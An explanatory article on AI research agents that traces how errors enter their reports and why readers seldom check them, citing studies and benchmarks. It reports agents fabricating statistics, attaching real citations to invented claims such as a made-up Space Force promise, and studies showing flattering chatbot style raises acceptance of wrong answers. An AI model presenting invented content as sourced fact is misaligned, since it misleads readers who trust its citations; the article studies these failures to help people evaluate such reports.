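# Research agents that write finished reports, and how to check them

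## What a research agent does between question and report

A research agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a question in ordinary words, searches the web, reads some of what it finds and writes a report with citations, usually within minutes. OpenAI and Google call their agents "deep research", while Anthropic and Perplexity call theirs "Research". OpenAI's user guide, *Deep research* (2025), recommends the product for getting oriented in an unfamiliar field, comparing options or preparing a brief, and lists consulting, finance and law among the kinds of work it supports.

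An agent is a system that chooses its own next step. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, centres its definition on adaptive planning and repeated use of tools, meaning that what the agent finds in one search changes what it searches for next.

A search engine only returns a ranked list of links, and the user picks which to open, reads the pages and knows, at least roughly, what they skipped. A chatbot that makes a single web search writes a short answer from the passages that best match the query. A research agent selects and reads the sources for the user, and makes many small decisions about what to ignore. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends ordinary search for quick facts and deep research for questions that require reading and combining many sources.

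Some writers use the term more widely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action, including "AI scientist" systems that write code and run experiments. The agents that companies sell as "deep research" are a narrower kind that mainly reads and reports.

### From question to report

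In October 2026 the technology presenter Mikah Sargent asked four of these products how to upgrade a house in Sacramento to a heat pump, which rebates and tax credits apply, and what to ask an installer (TWiT.tv, *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity*, 2026). Published designs share enough steps that we can follow such a question through them. The research trail is the record of those steps (the plan, queries, results seen, pages opened, notes and drafts).

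The agent starts with a plan. It might split the heat-pump question into federal tax credits, state and utility rebates, and the choice of installer. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system built at the Amsterdam company Zeta Alpha in which every item of the plan is a task with a search query and a short instruction on what to look for. The plan leaves out other readings of the question, such as whether this house should have a heat pump at all. This can happen before the agent has searched the web, as in MS-Agent, one of three open-source systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes. ChatGPT and Gemini let the user see and edit the plan, but a colleague who receives the finished report can't see it.

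The agent then sends queries to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results for each one. The agent opens only some of them. The unopened pages are probably the largest share of what it discards, and a reader has little chance of recovering them because the same query may return a different list next month. In 2025, Huang and colleagues described Google's agent as searching across hundreds to thousands of web pages; the Gemini report that Sargent received cited 40 sources. The choice of sources also varies a good deal between products. Perplexity's report cited 17 sources, all of them official, while Gemini's relied mostly on blogs and vendors. A reader can see this difference in the citations, but can't see which official pages Gemini's agent found and passed over.

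An agent may open a page without reading all of it. DeepResearcher, one system in Huang and colleagues' survey, reads a page segment by segment and decides after each whether to read the next. Zeta Alpha's readers take documents in batches and copy out only the snippets that fit their instructions. So an income limit in the last paragraph of a rebate page reaches the report only if the agent got that far and judged the limit relevant. A citation normally gives the page's address but doesn't show how much of the page the agent used.

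A research agent's run can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), sometimes millions, but a model can take in only a limited number at once, called its context window. Many systems therefore replace pages with summaries, which Huang and colleagues point out can lose detail that later steps need. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. These working notes seldom reach the user, let alone the report's readers.

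Synthesis discards more material. In Zeta Alpha's system, an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a "mini-report". It is designed to remove duplicates, reconcile or flag conflicts, and throw out weak evidence. If two pages give different amounts for the same rebate, the aggregator may drop one. The planner then checks what is still missing and either issues new tasks or stops. It may stop because it has enough information or because it has reached its computing limit, and the finished report need not include the reason.

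Finally, the agent writes the draft with its citations, which can be attached in at least two ways. Zeta Alpha's system tags every snippet with an identifier made from the page's address, keeps the tag through each rewrite and turns the tags into a reference list at the end. Anthropic's system passes the finished text to a separate citation agent, which searches the report and the documents for places where citations belong. A citation added this second way shows which document seems to support a sentence, which may not be the document the sentence came from.

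### One model in a loop, or a planner with researchers

Builders arrange these steps in two common ways. The simpler uses a single model in a loop, which reasons, runs a search or opens a page, and reads the result, repeating this until it starts to write. OpenAI's first version of deep research worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained a version of its o3 model on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outcomes, and the model learned to plan, backtrack and react to what it found. Because the same model opens the pages and writes the report, the text of those pages may still be in its context window when it drafts a sentence, unless the system has already cut or summarised it.

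The alternative is a planner that sends out several researchers at once and a writer, sometimes the planner itself, that combines their findings. In Anthropic's version, a lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own context window, and each condenses its findings before passing them up. Working in parallel lets the agents search more widely. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group found them by dividing up the work, while a single agent searching step by step failed. On the company's internal test, the group outperformed the single agent by 90.2 per cent. But the group uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

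The less obvious drawback is that the writer works at a distance from the sources. At Zeta Alpha, the readers turn pages into snippets, the aggregator turns snippets into mini-reports, and the writer combines the mini-reports. The writer never receives the web pages, only text that has been selected and rewritten twice. Hirsch and colleagues found the same division of roles in all three of their systems, which in May 2026 held the top three places among open-source entries on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of such agents. A searcher compresses what the search engine returns, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In MS-Agent, the searcher runs on GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the system's three models, and the orchestrator runs on GPT-5, the strongest, which works from what the weaker models wrote.

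Anthropic and Hirsch and colleagues both compare the result to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. Both offer partial remedies. Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work to files and pass on a reference, so that no agent has to restate it, and its citation agent goes back to the documents at the end. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator raw snippets instead of the researchers' notes and separately told it to avoid uncited information. With both changes, the share of claims that the cited sources supported rose by 5 per cent.

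A reader usually cannot tell from a report which design produced it. The prose is equally smooth in both cases.

### From WebGPT to the products of late 2026

Huang and colleagues trace research agents to WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI research model that could navigate the web and combine what it found. Their table of systems lists STORM, a Stanford project that drafts Wikipedia-style articles with references, under July 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Google released Deep Research in its Gemini assistant in December 2024. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a product of the same name, which took 5 to 30 minutes per report and showed a summary of its steps and sources in a sidebar. OpenAI warned at launch that the product could make up facts, might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty. Perplexity and Elon Musk's xAI released rivals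 the same month, Microsoft followed in March, and Anthropic had described its own by June.

The product names have stayed the same while the models behind them changed. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version of deep research based on o4-mini and automatically switched users to it when they used up their allowance of the full version, so two reports from the same account in the same month could come from different models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported that the company replaced both models with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* reported that OpenAI's agent still used GPT-5.2 two months later, although the company offered GPT-5.4. OpenAI now says only that deep research uses its "latest models", and lets users pick an older one.

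Google has given more detail about the versions it sells to software developers. In April 2026, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fast one for interactive use and a slower one for jobs such as preparing a due diligence report overnight. Google says they run on the same infrastructure as the research features of the Gemini app.

| Product | Model, as last stated | Minutes in Sargent's test | Sources cited |
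|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | GPT-5.2 in early 2026; since then "latest models" | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Research | Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's 2025 tests | 5 | 50 |
| Perplexity Research | No fixed model in Huang and colleagues' 2025 survey | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro in the developer versions | 7 | 40 |

Sargent also ran ChatGPT's ordinary web search as a control. It took two and a half minutes, cited 12 sources and got the key facts on rebates and tax credits right, while ChatGPT's deep research got the tax credit wrong. The test covered only one question, and TWiT.tv labels its write-up as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the result can't be used to rank the products. It does give a rough idea of how long a run takes, and it is a reason not to assume that the longer process is more reliable.

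Users can see more of the research trail than they could in 2025. ChatGPT proposes a plan that the user can change, shows progress while it works and accepts interruptions. The finished report opens in a view with a list of "sources used" and an activity history. Google's developer versions offer a plan for review and live summaries of the agent's reasoning. Tools could still keep a much fuller record. Neither company's listed features include the search results that the agent passed over or the notes from which it wrote. ChatGPT users can download a report as a Word file or PDF, but OpenAI describes the activity history as part of the view inside ChatGPT and doesn't say whether the download includes it. Someone who gets the file by email may have to ask the sender for the history. Existing evaluations also largely judge the final report and leave the intermediate steps unexamined, according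 to *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026).

### Claims, support, accuracy and coverage

A claim is a statement in a report that could be true or false. Studies usually count one claim per sentence, which is convenient but a little crude, since a long sentence can make several. A cited source supports a claim if someone who reads the source would agree that it states or implies the claim. A claim is factually accurate if it is true on all the available evidence, whether or not the cited source supports it.

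Suppose the heat-pump report says, "Homeowners who install a heat pump can claim 30 per cent of the cost as a federal tax credit," and cites an installer's blog from two years ago that gives exactly that figure. The source supports the sentence, but if Congress has since ended the credit, the sentence is false, and anyone who checks it only against the blog will miss the error. Sometimes a true sentence also cites a page that never mentions the subject.

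The literature does not distinguish factuality from support. Hirsch and colleagues measure "citation recall", the fraction of claims that their cited sources support, and call it the standard factuality metric for such reports. Anthropic graded its own agent for "factual accuracy" by checking whether claims matched sources. Both measure support, so a high factuality score does not necessarily mean the claims are true.

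Coverage is the share of the relevant sources or findings that the report took into account. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, "completeness", is narrower because it measures only whether the report deals with every aspect the user requested. A report could be complete in that sense, and every sentence in it could be supported and true, yet it could still miss a rebate from the local utility worth more than everything it lists. Checking the citations won't reveal the omission, because no sentence in the report mentions that rebate.

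## How errors enter a report at each stage

A heat-pump report can omit a utility rebate because of a flaw in the agent's plan, searches or notes, and the omission looks the same to the reader in each case. Errors in the text also start at different steps, each of which typically goes wrong in its own way.

### From the plan to the conclusion

A plan often goes wrong by leaving out a condition. Suppose a landlord asks, "Which heat-pump rebates can I get for a house I rent out?" and the plan contains the task "Find heat-pump rebates for Sacramento homeowners." Even if every later search goes well, the report will describe rebates the landlord can't claim. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* tested five agents on deliberately difficult questions and found that they gave no attention to between 4 and 28 per cent of the conditions, depending on the agent, while less than 4 per cent of their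 steps went in a wrong direction. An agent can lose a condition by dropping a single word. In an example from *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent needs to know when a film's story takes place but shortens "American Pie 4 story setting time" to "American Pie 4 story time", which may return the release date instead.

The search results then include better and worse sources on the same point, and the agent may rely on a worse one. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines a Gemini report on the market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which electric trains draw current. The report assumed that strips on urban rail vehicles are replaced about six times a year, a rate the agent took from a 2017 industry report about high-speed trains. The agent had also found a 2023 paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou metro,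 which it cited elsewhere in the report but did not use for the estimate.

Agents seem more likely to use material that is repeated across sources. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* grouped retrieved passages by content. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, agents ignored 84 per cent of the small groups and 74 per cent of the large ones. An agent is therefore probably more likely to use a figure that twenty installers' blogs repeat than a correction that appears on one official page.

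An agent can take wrong notes from an accurate page. A programme's page might read, "Households earning up to 80 per cent of the area's median income qualify," and the agent might write, "The programme pays up to 80 per cent of the cost." Sometimes the software that fetches the page causes the error. In 11.2 per cent of the 384 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, a relevant page was inaccessible or arrived with text missing.

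Note-taking also strips out qualifiers. A study might report, "Heating bills fell by 20 per cent in the 40 homes we monitored," and the agent might note, "Heat pumps cut heating bills by 20 per cent." Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The most common change was from a finding about a stated number or share of people to one about people in general. When models and experts summarized the same medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. The newest models tested date from early 2025 and none worked as a research agent, so the rates may not hold today. But an agent does the same task when it takes notes,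 and nobody normally compares those notes with the source page.

When the agent merges its notes, it can join findings from different sources under one citation. In a run that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a press release from the accounting firm PwC announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI, and other documents supplied a percentage. The researcher wrote in a note that the investment "represents roughly 0.5% of annual fee income" and cited only the press release. Someone who opens the press release will find the investment there and may well assume that the percentage is there too.

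The conclusion, the last step, can go further than the evidence. In an example from Peters and Chin-Yee, "OCD patients benefit from CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder) becomes "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients". A recommendation also depends on costs and alternatives, which the original study may not have examined.

### Tracing a bad sentence to its origin

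Comparing a report with the pages it cites can show that a sentence lacks support, but not how the error arose. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each sentence with the material available to the component that wrote it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems they examined, the orchestrator writes the final report from the planner's plan, the researchers' notes and a list of verified sources. The comparison includes this list, even though it holds only titles and addresses, because the orchestrator sometimes bases a sentence on a title alone.

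A language model, GPT-5 mini, does the comparison, first copying out verbatim every passage in those inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't support all of it, the method records a hallucination, meaning content that the component made up. If they do, the method sets aside the passages without citations and tests the sentence again. If it now fails, it must have relied on uncited material. The method then checks the sentence's own citations, which may be missing or may cover only some of the passages. If the sentence passes all these tests, the method goes back to the note that supplied the passage and tests that note against what the researcher had read. It repeats this until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

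The team ran this on 20 questions. They sampled sentences from every component to measure its error rate, and separately traced the unsupported sentences in the final reports to the component that introduced the error.

| System | Component | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
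| AI-Q | Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as its researchers, but it introduced most of the errors that reached the user. One reason is that many of the researchers' bad sentences never get into the report. Another is that the method for tracing errors works backward from the finished report and stops at the first error it finds. If the orchestrator drops the citation from a sentence based on a researcher's note that was also wrong, the method attributes the whole error to the orchestrator.

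About 70 per cent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the most common was dropping the citation. In one case a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note without the reference. Such a sentence may well be true, but the reader can't check it. Hallucinations are worse. They made up roughly 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 95 per cent in TrajectoryKit's, where they were typically an exact statistic attached to a real source that doesn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every step. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the arrangement of components, but they didn't test this by swapping models within one system.

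Some errors passed through the whole chain. For a question about space between the Earth and the Moon, AI-Q's search tool produced a summary saying that the US Space Force had promised to put its tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this promise. The researcher repeated the claim and cited real articles for it, and the orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately and kept the citations. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that don't exist. The orchestrator condensed it to "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities", which is much harder to recognise as false than a made-up command.

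To test how well the method locates errors, human annotators labelled 50 AI-Q sentences using the same categories. The method's label matched the annotators' final label for 76 per cent of them, and it chose the same supporting passages for 75 per cent of the relevant sentences. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the annotators. With about one label in four wrong, the method is probably accurate enough to show that AI-Q's orchestrator introduces most of the errors, but not to settle where a particular sentence went wrong. The annotators didn't check sentences from the other two systems.

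### Other attempts to classify failures

Zhang and colleagues built FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items, and derived a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure from about 1,000 finished reports. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts tested and refined them over three rounds.

| Group | Kinds of failure, with their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.1%) | Shallow analysis 11.1%; misunderstood request 10.6%; rigid plan 5.6%; narrow scope 0.9% |
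| Retrieval (33.1%) | Too little outside information 16.3%; no verification 8.7%; poor integration of sources 2.9%; no distinction between reliable and unreliable sources 2.9%; poor use of information already found 2.3% |
| Generation (38.8%) | Fabrication 19.0%; wrong style or format 10.7%; lack of rigour 4.3%; padding 2.5%; poor structure 2.3% |

Fabrication is the largest category. One report on famous investors gave a private fund an audited annual return of 30.2 per cent over twenty years, although such figures are generally not public. Fabrication is listed under "generation" because it becomes visible at that stage, but in the same data it tended to occur together with too little outside information. An invented figure may therefore often begin with a search that found nothing.

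The shares also depend on the models that helped with the coding. In a sample analysis in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro treats two events dated July 2025 as future and therefore false, although the paper is from December 2025. Some supposed fabrications may be real events that postdate the model's training data.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* traces hallucination through the whole run. It reconstructs each agent's visible steps from its web interface and breaks them into single actions and claims. Its taxonomy separates claims that the agent's sources don't support, relevant evidence that the agent found but neglected, failures to follow the request, and later steps built on an earlier falsehood. The last kind made up less than 2 per cent of planned actions, but that figure doesn't cover claims. The study also linked false claims to later ones that followed from them, and found that more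 than 57 per cent of the original errors in Gemini's and OpenAI's runs fell in the first third of the run.

Li and colleagues also found that most failures began early. They examined 384 runs that ended in a wrong answer and identified the earliest error that the agent never corrected. This error occurred when the agent broke up the question in 65.6 per cent of the runs, during the search in 24.2 per cent and during the final reasoning in 10.2 per cent. Li and colleagues work forwards to the first mistake, while Hirsch and colleagues work backwards to the last, which helps explain why their results look opposite. A narrow plan can also lead to a wrong answer without producing any unsupported sentences, so a method that only traces unsupported sentences will rarely attribute the error to the plan.

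Where errors enter also depends on the type of task. According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), agents had already taken a wrong direction in about 78 per cent of their failed runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. The figure was only about 6 per cent on GAIA, a test for general assistants, where more of the failures came during synthesis. All of these are short-answer tests. The writer of a long report has many more chances to add something false, so the 65.6 per cent shouldn't be applied to reports.

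All the taxonomies except Hirsch and colleagues', which covers only support and citations, include a planning failure in which the agent misreads the request or loses part of it. Only Li and colleagues' has no separate category for invention. The taxonomies disagree mainly about where summarising belongs. *AgentHallu* (2026), which classifies hallucinations in agents of many kinds, puts a misleading summary under retrieval, while *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* treats summarising as a separate stage. A statement that "a third of errors come from retrieval" therefore means little unless the reader knows which taxonomy was used.

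### How errors accumulate

Suppose that reading, note-taking, merging and writing each preserve a claim correctly 97 per cent of the time, and that errors at different stages are independent. About 89 per cent of claims (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) would still be correct after all four stages. A report with 100 claims would contain about 11 wrong ones, even though each stage looks reliable by itself.

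Real agents don't follow this formula. In AI-Q, 96.2 per cent of the searcher's snippets, 29.2 per cent of the researchers' sentences and 69.1 per cent of the orchestrator's sentences passed the test used by Hirsch and colleagues. Multiplying these rates predicts that 19 per cent of claims would come through intact, but the cited sources supported 58.7 per cent of the claims in the final reports. The comparison is rough, because the component tests check each component's output against its inputs, while the final figure comes from checking claims against the cited pages. Still, the orchestrator is selective about which sentences it takes from the notes, and it probably leaves out many of the bad ones.

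A later component can also repair an error or make it worse. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in multi-agent question-answering systems, sometimes in the agents' shared input and sometimes at a single agent. They measured how each agent reacted to bad input and used this to predict how much the final output would change. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The damage depends on where an error enters and which agents receive it, which a single survival rate per stage does not capture.

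A single misreading can also cause several errors. If a researcher misreads a page, every sentence that relies on its note about that page will repeat the mistake. Agents also make more use of what they find early. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* reports that they used far fewer passages from the later part of a run, even when the later search results were more relevant. An early misunderstanding may therefore persist after the agent has found the page that would correct it.

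When several claims rest on the same note, one mistake in the note can spoil them all, so errors cluster in some reports even if the average stays the same. Suppose a report makes 100 claims from ten notes, ten claims to a note, and each note has an 11 per cent chance of being wrong and spoiling all its claims. The average is still about 11 wrong claims per report, but about three reports in ten will have no errors, and the rest will have 10, 20 or more. If each claim were wrong independently, a report without errors would be extremely rare. So one bad sentence makes the others that rest on the same source more suspect, but a reader who finds ten good sentences from one source has learned little about the rest of the report.

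### Where each kind of error becomes visible

Some errors are visible in the report itself, at least to a reader who knows the original question. The landlord can see that the report never mentions rented houses. Readers can also spot missing citations and some failures to combine sources. For example, a report on tablet computers in Zhang and colleagues' collection claimed to cover more than 25 models but gave specifications for only 14. A sweeping recommendation that mentions no uncertainty is a warning sign, but the reader has to check the source to learn whether the evidence justifies it.

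Misread figures, lost qualifiers and merged findings usually look fine until someone opens the cited source. The same is true of the Space Force's promise, which came with links to real articles. Opening the source also shows who published the information and when, so a reader can recognise a weak source. But opening only the cited page won't reveal that a better source existed or that the page itself is wrong.

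Readers need the research trail to find out why something is missing or where an error began. They could discover the missing utility rebate by searching again, but only the trail can show whether the agent never looked for it or found it and dropped it. The trail also shows how far an error is likely to spread, because a slip in the orchestrator's wording may affect one sentence, while a mistake in a researcher's note can affect every sentence based on it. Even a complete trail doesn't include pages that the agent's searches never returned.

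## Why readers check a finished report too little

Readers seldom open the sources that would expose a misread figure or a lost qualifier. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), from the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, reports a study in which 12 undergraduates questioned nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references to them, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on one.

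ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at about 22 per cent and 12 per cent. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5 across the systems. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on Qwen, whose references the researchers graded least accurate of the nine systems.

We can't learn from twelve students how an analyst treats a report that a client is paying for, and the systems date from July 2025. Cursor movements are also an imperfect measure of attention. The answers were short and little depended on them, and a student who already knows why leaves change colour in autumn has little reason to open a reference. Still, the students' task was to judge accuracy, and they left most references unopened.

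Readers might check a finished report too little for at least four reasons. Most of the evidence for these reasons comes from short chatbot answers, so it applies to research reports only by analogy.

### Fluent prose as a sign of competence

Clear, specific writing about heat-pump rebates is some evidence that a human writer knows the subject, because it is hard to write that way without knowing it. A language model writes just as clearly and specifically when the content is invented, as in AI-Q's made-up cloud procedure.

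*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews several experiments on this effect. In one, by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In another, by Anderl and colleagues (2024), readers found information more credible in a conversation than as static text, and became worse at spotting inaccuracies. The second result may not apply to research reports, which look more like encyclopedia articles than chats.

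Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which separates style from content better than most. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. About half the participants got neutral answers, and the others got the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm version. Only seven people mentioned warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers.

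I would not lean heavily on the size of that effect.

The difference in agreement was one of many comparisons, with a p-value of 0.03, and warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. But the two versions contained the same facts, so the difference, if real, came from style.

### Citations as a sign that someone has checked

A row of links suggests that somebody has compared the text with its sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

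A much larger data set shows a similar pattern in what people prefer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and chose the better one. In a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how much each feature of an answer adds to its chance of winning, answers were more likely to win if they had more citations (a coefficient of 0.209) or were longer (0.334).

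For a subset of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. In either case, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalised scale would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to about 57 per cent. These users, on the whole, did not seem to distinguish between citations that supported a claim and citations that didn't. The analysis is correlational, though, and a vote for an answer doesn't show that the voter believed it or left it unchecked.

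Researchers seem harder to impress with extra citations. *SciArena* (2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature, and its voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of those comparisons, judged by 102 researchers, and controlled for the answers' length and content. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while spreading the citations over more sources, also by one standard deviation, raised it by 1.8 points. The effects had the same direction in a second set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, who also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

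The evidence closest to research reports comes from the literature reviews that *OmniScientist* (2025) examined. There, however, answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. Some of that preference may be deserved, since a review with more references may cover more of the literature. The number of citations is still a poor guide to quality, as Gemini's long list of blogs and vendors in Sargent's test showed.

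### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can affect readers even when a report is plainly written and has no citations, because they assume the system has already done that work.

Yazan and colleagues made it easy for participants to check a chatbot's answers. Every question page had a web search button, and participants could use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. Only 1 per cent of those page visits came from links in the chatbot's answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was correct had no detectable effect on whether they looked.

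The 63 may understate the problem. The researchers had removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished very quickly, along with some who gave near-identical ratings and consulted nothing. Participants also knew the extension was recording their browsing, which may have encouraged them to check.

Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants were anchored to the chatbot's answer and took a single agreeing page as confirmation. The questions probably contributed, because the researchers picked ones for which search results are misleading. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but many web pages name Asian elephants, based on a better-known 2006 study.

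General suspicion doesn't help much. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones.

### What a reader misses by not searching

Someone who spends an afternoon researching heat-pump rebates learns things that never enter the final report, such as that two official pages give different amounts, that most blogs copy the same figure, and that one programme closed in the spring. When they later read "The rebate is $3,000", they can compare it with what they found. Someone who reads the same sentence in an agent's report can compare it only with the rest of the report.

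This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw on general research into how people work with automated systems. Automating information gathering often improves performance, while automating decisions can leave people knowing less about the context and less able to detect errors. A research agent does some of both, since it gathers sources and decides what they show. A direct test would have some people do the search and others read an agent's report, then compare how many planted errors each group caught.

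Less searching doesn't always lead to a worse result. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people had to choose the best of several options. ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users and chose about as well. But the experiment didn't measure what the participants understood afterwards.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer about it. People who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check outside sources.

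### What people say about checking, and what they do

Many researchers don't check references carefully, even though citations are part of their work. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed survey responses from 94 researchers, of whom 41.5 per cent said they copy reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 per cent said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Among users of AI tools, 17.3 per cent cite the tools' suggestions without reading the papers.

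*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a much more reassuring result from a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. It found that 84.6 per cent cross-check AI output against outside sources. Most respondents were under 35, well educated and daily users of AI.

The surveys measured different things. Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who named at least one outside source, so someone who looks up one answer in fifty counts the same as someone who looks up all of them. The typical respondent named one source, most often Google. Xu and colleagues asked reviewers about thorough checking, which is a much higher standard.

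People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 86.7 per cent reported verifying, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5 per cent who copy entries unchecked, and the researchers suspect that respondents overstated their diligence. Published papers offer some evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix in 16 papers at three conferences. The error may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, and evidently many authors didn't check the entry against the paper.

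People can also understate how much they check. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 wrote that they always checked, and 115 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. Browser records show that 82 people opened ordinary web pages on every question and only 54 did so on some questions but not others. The comparison is loose, because the written answers were open-ended and some people checked with other AI tools, but it suggests that many people who believe they check selectively actually follow a fixed habit.

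A colleague's "I checked it" is therefore worth little without details, so it helps to ask which claims they checked and which pages they opened.

### Which aids improve readers' judgement

If opening a source takes too much effort, a tool could show the reader the evidence directly. Irons and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with 162 people, 54 in each group. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened species, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the fact's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

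| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Trust in the AI, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 5.4 |

The explanations did harm, even though the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Because 70 per cent of the answers were correct, someone who accepted every answer would still have scored 70 per cent. For a checker, overall accuracy matters less than false passes, which are bad claims that the checker accepts as good.

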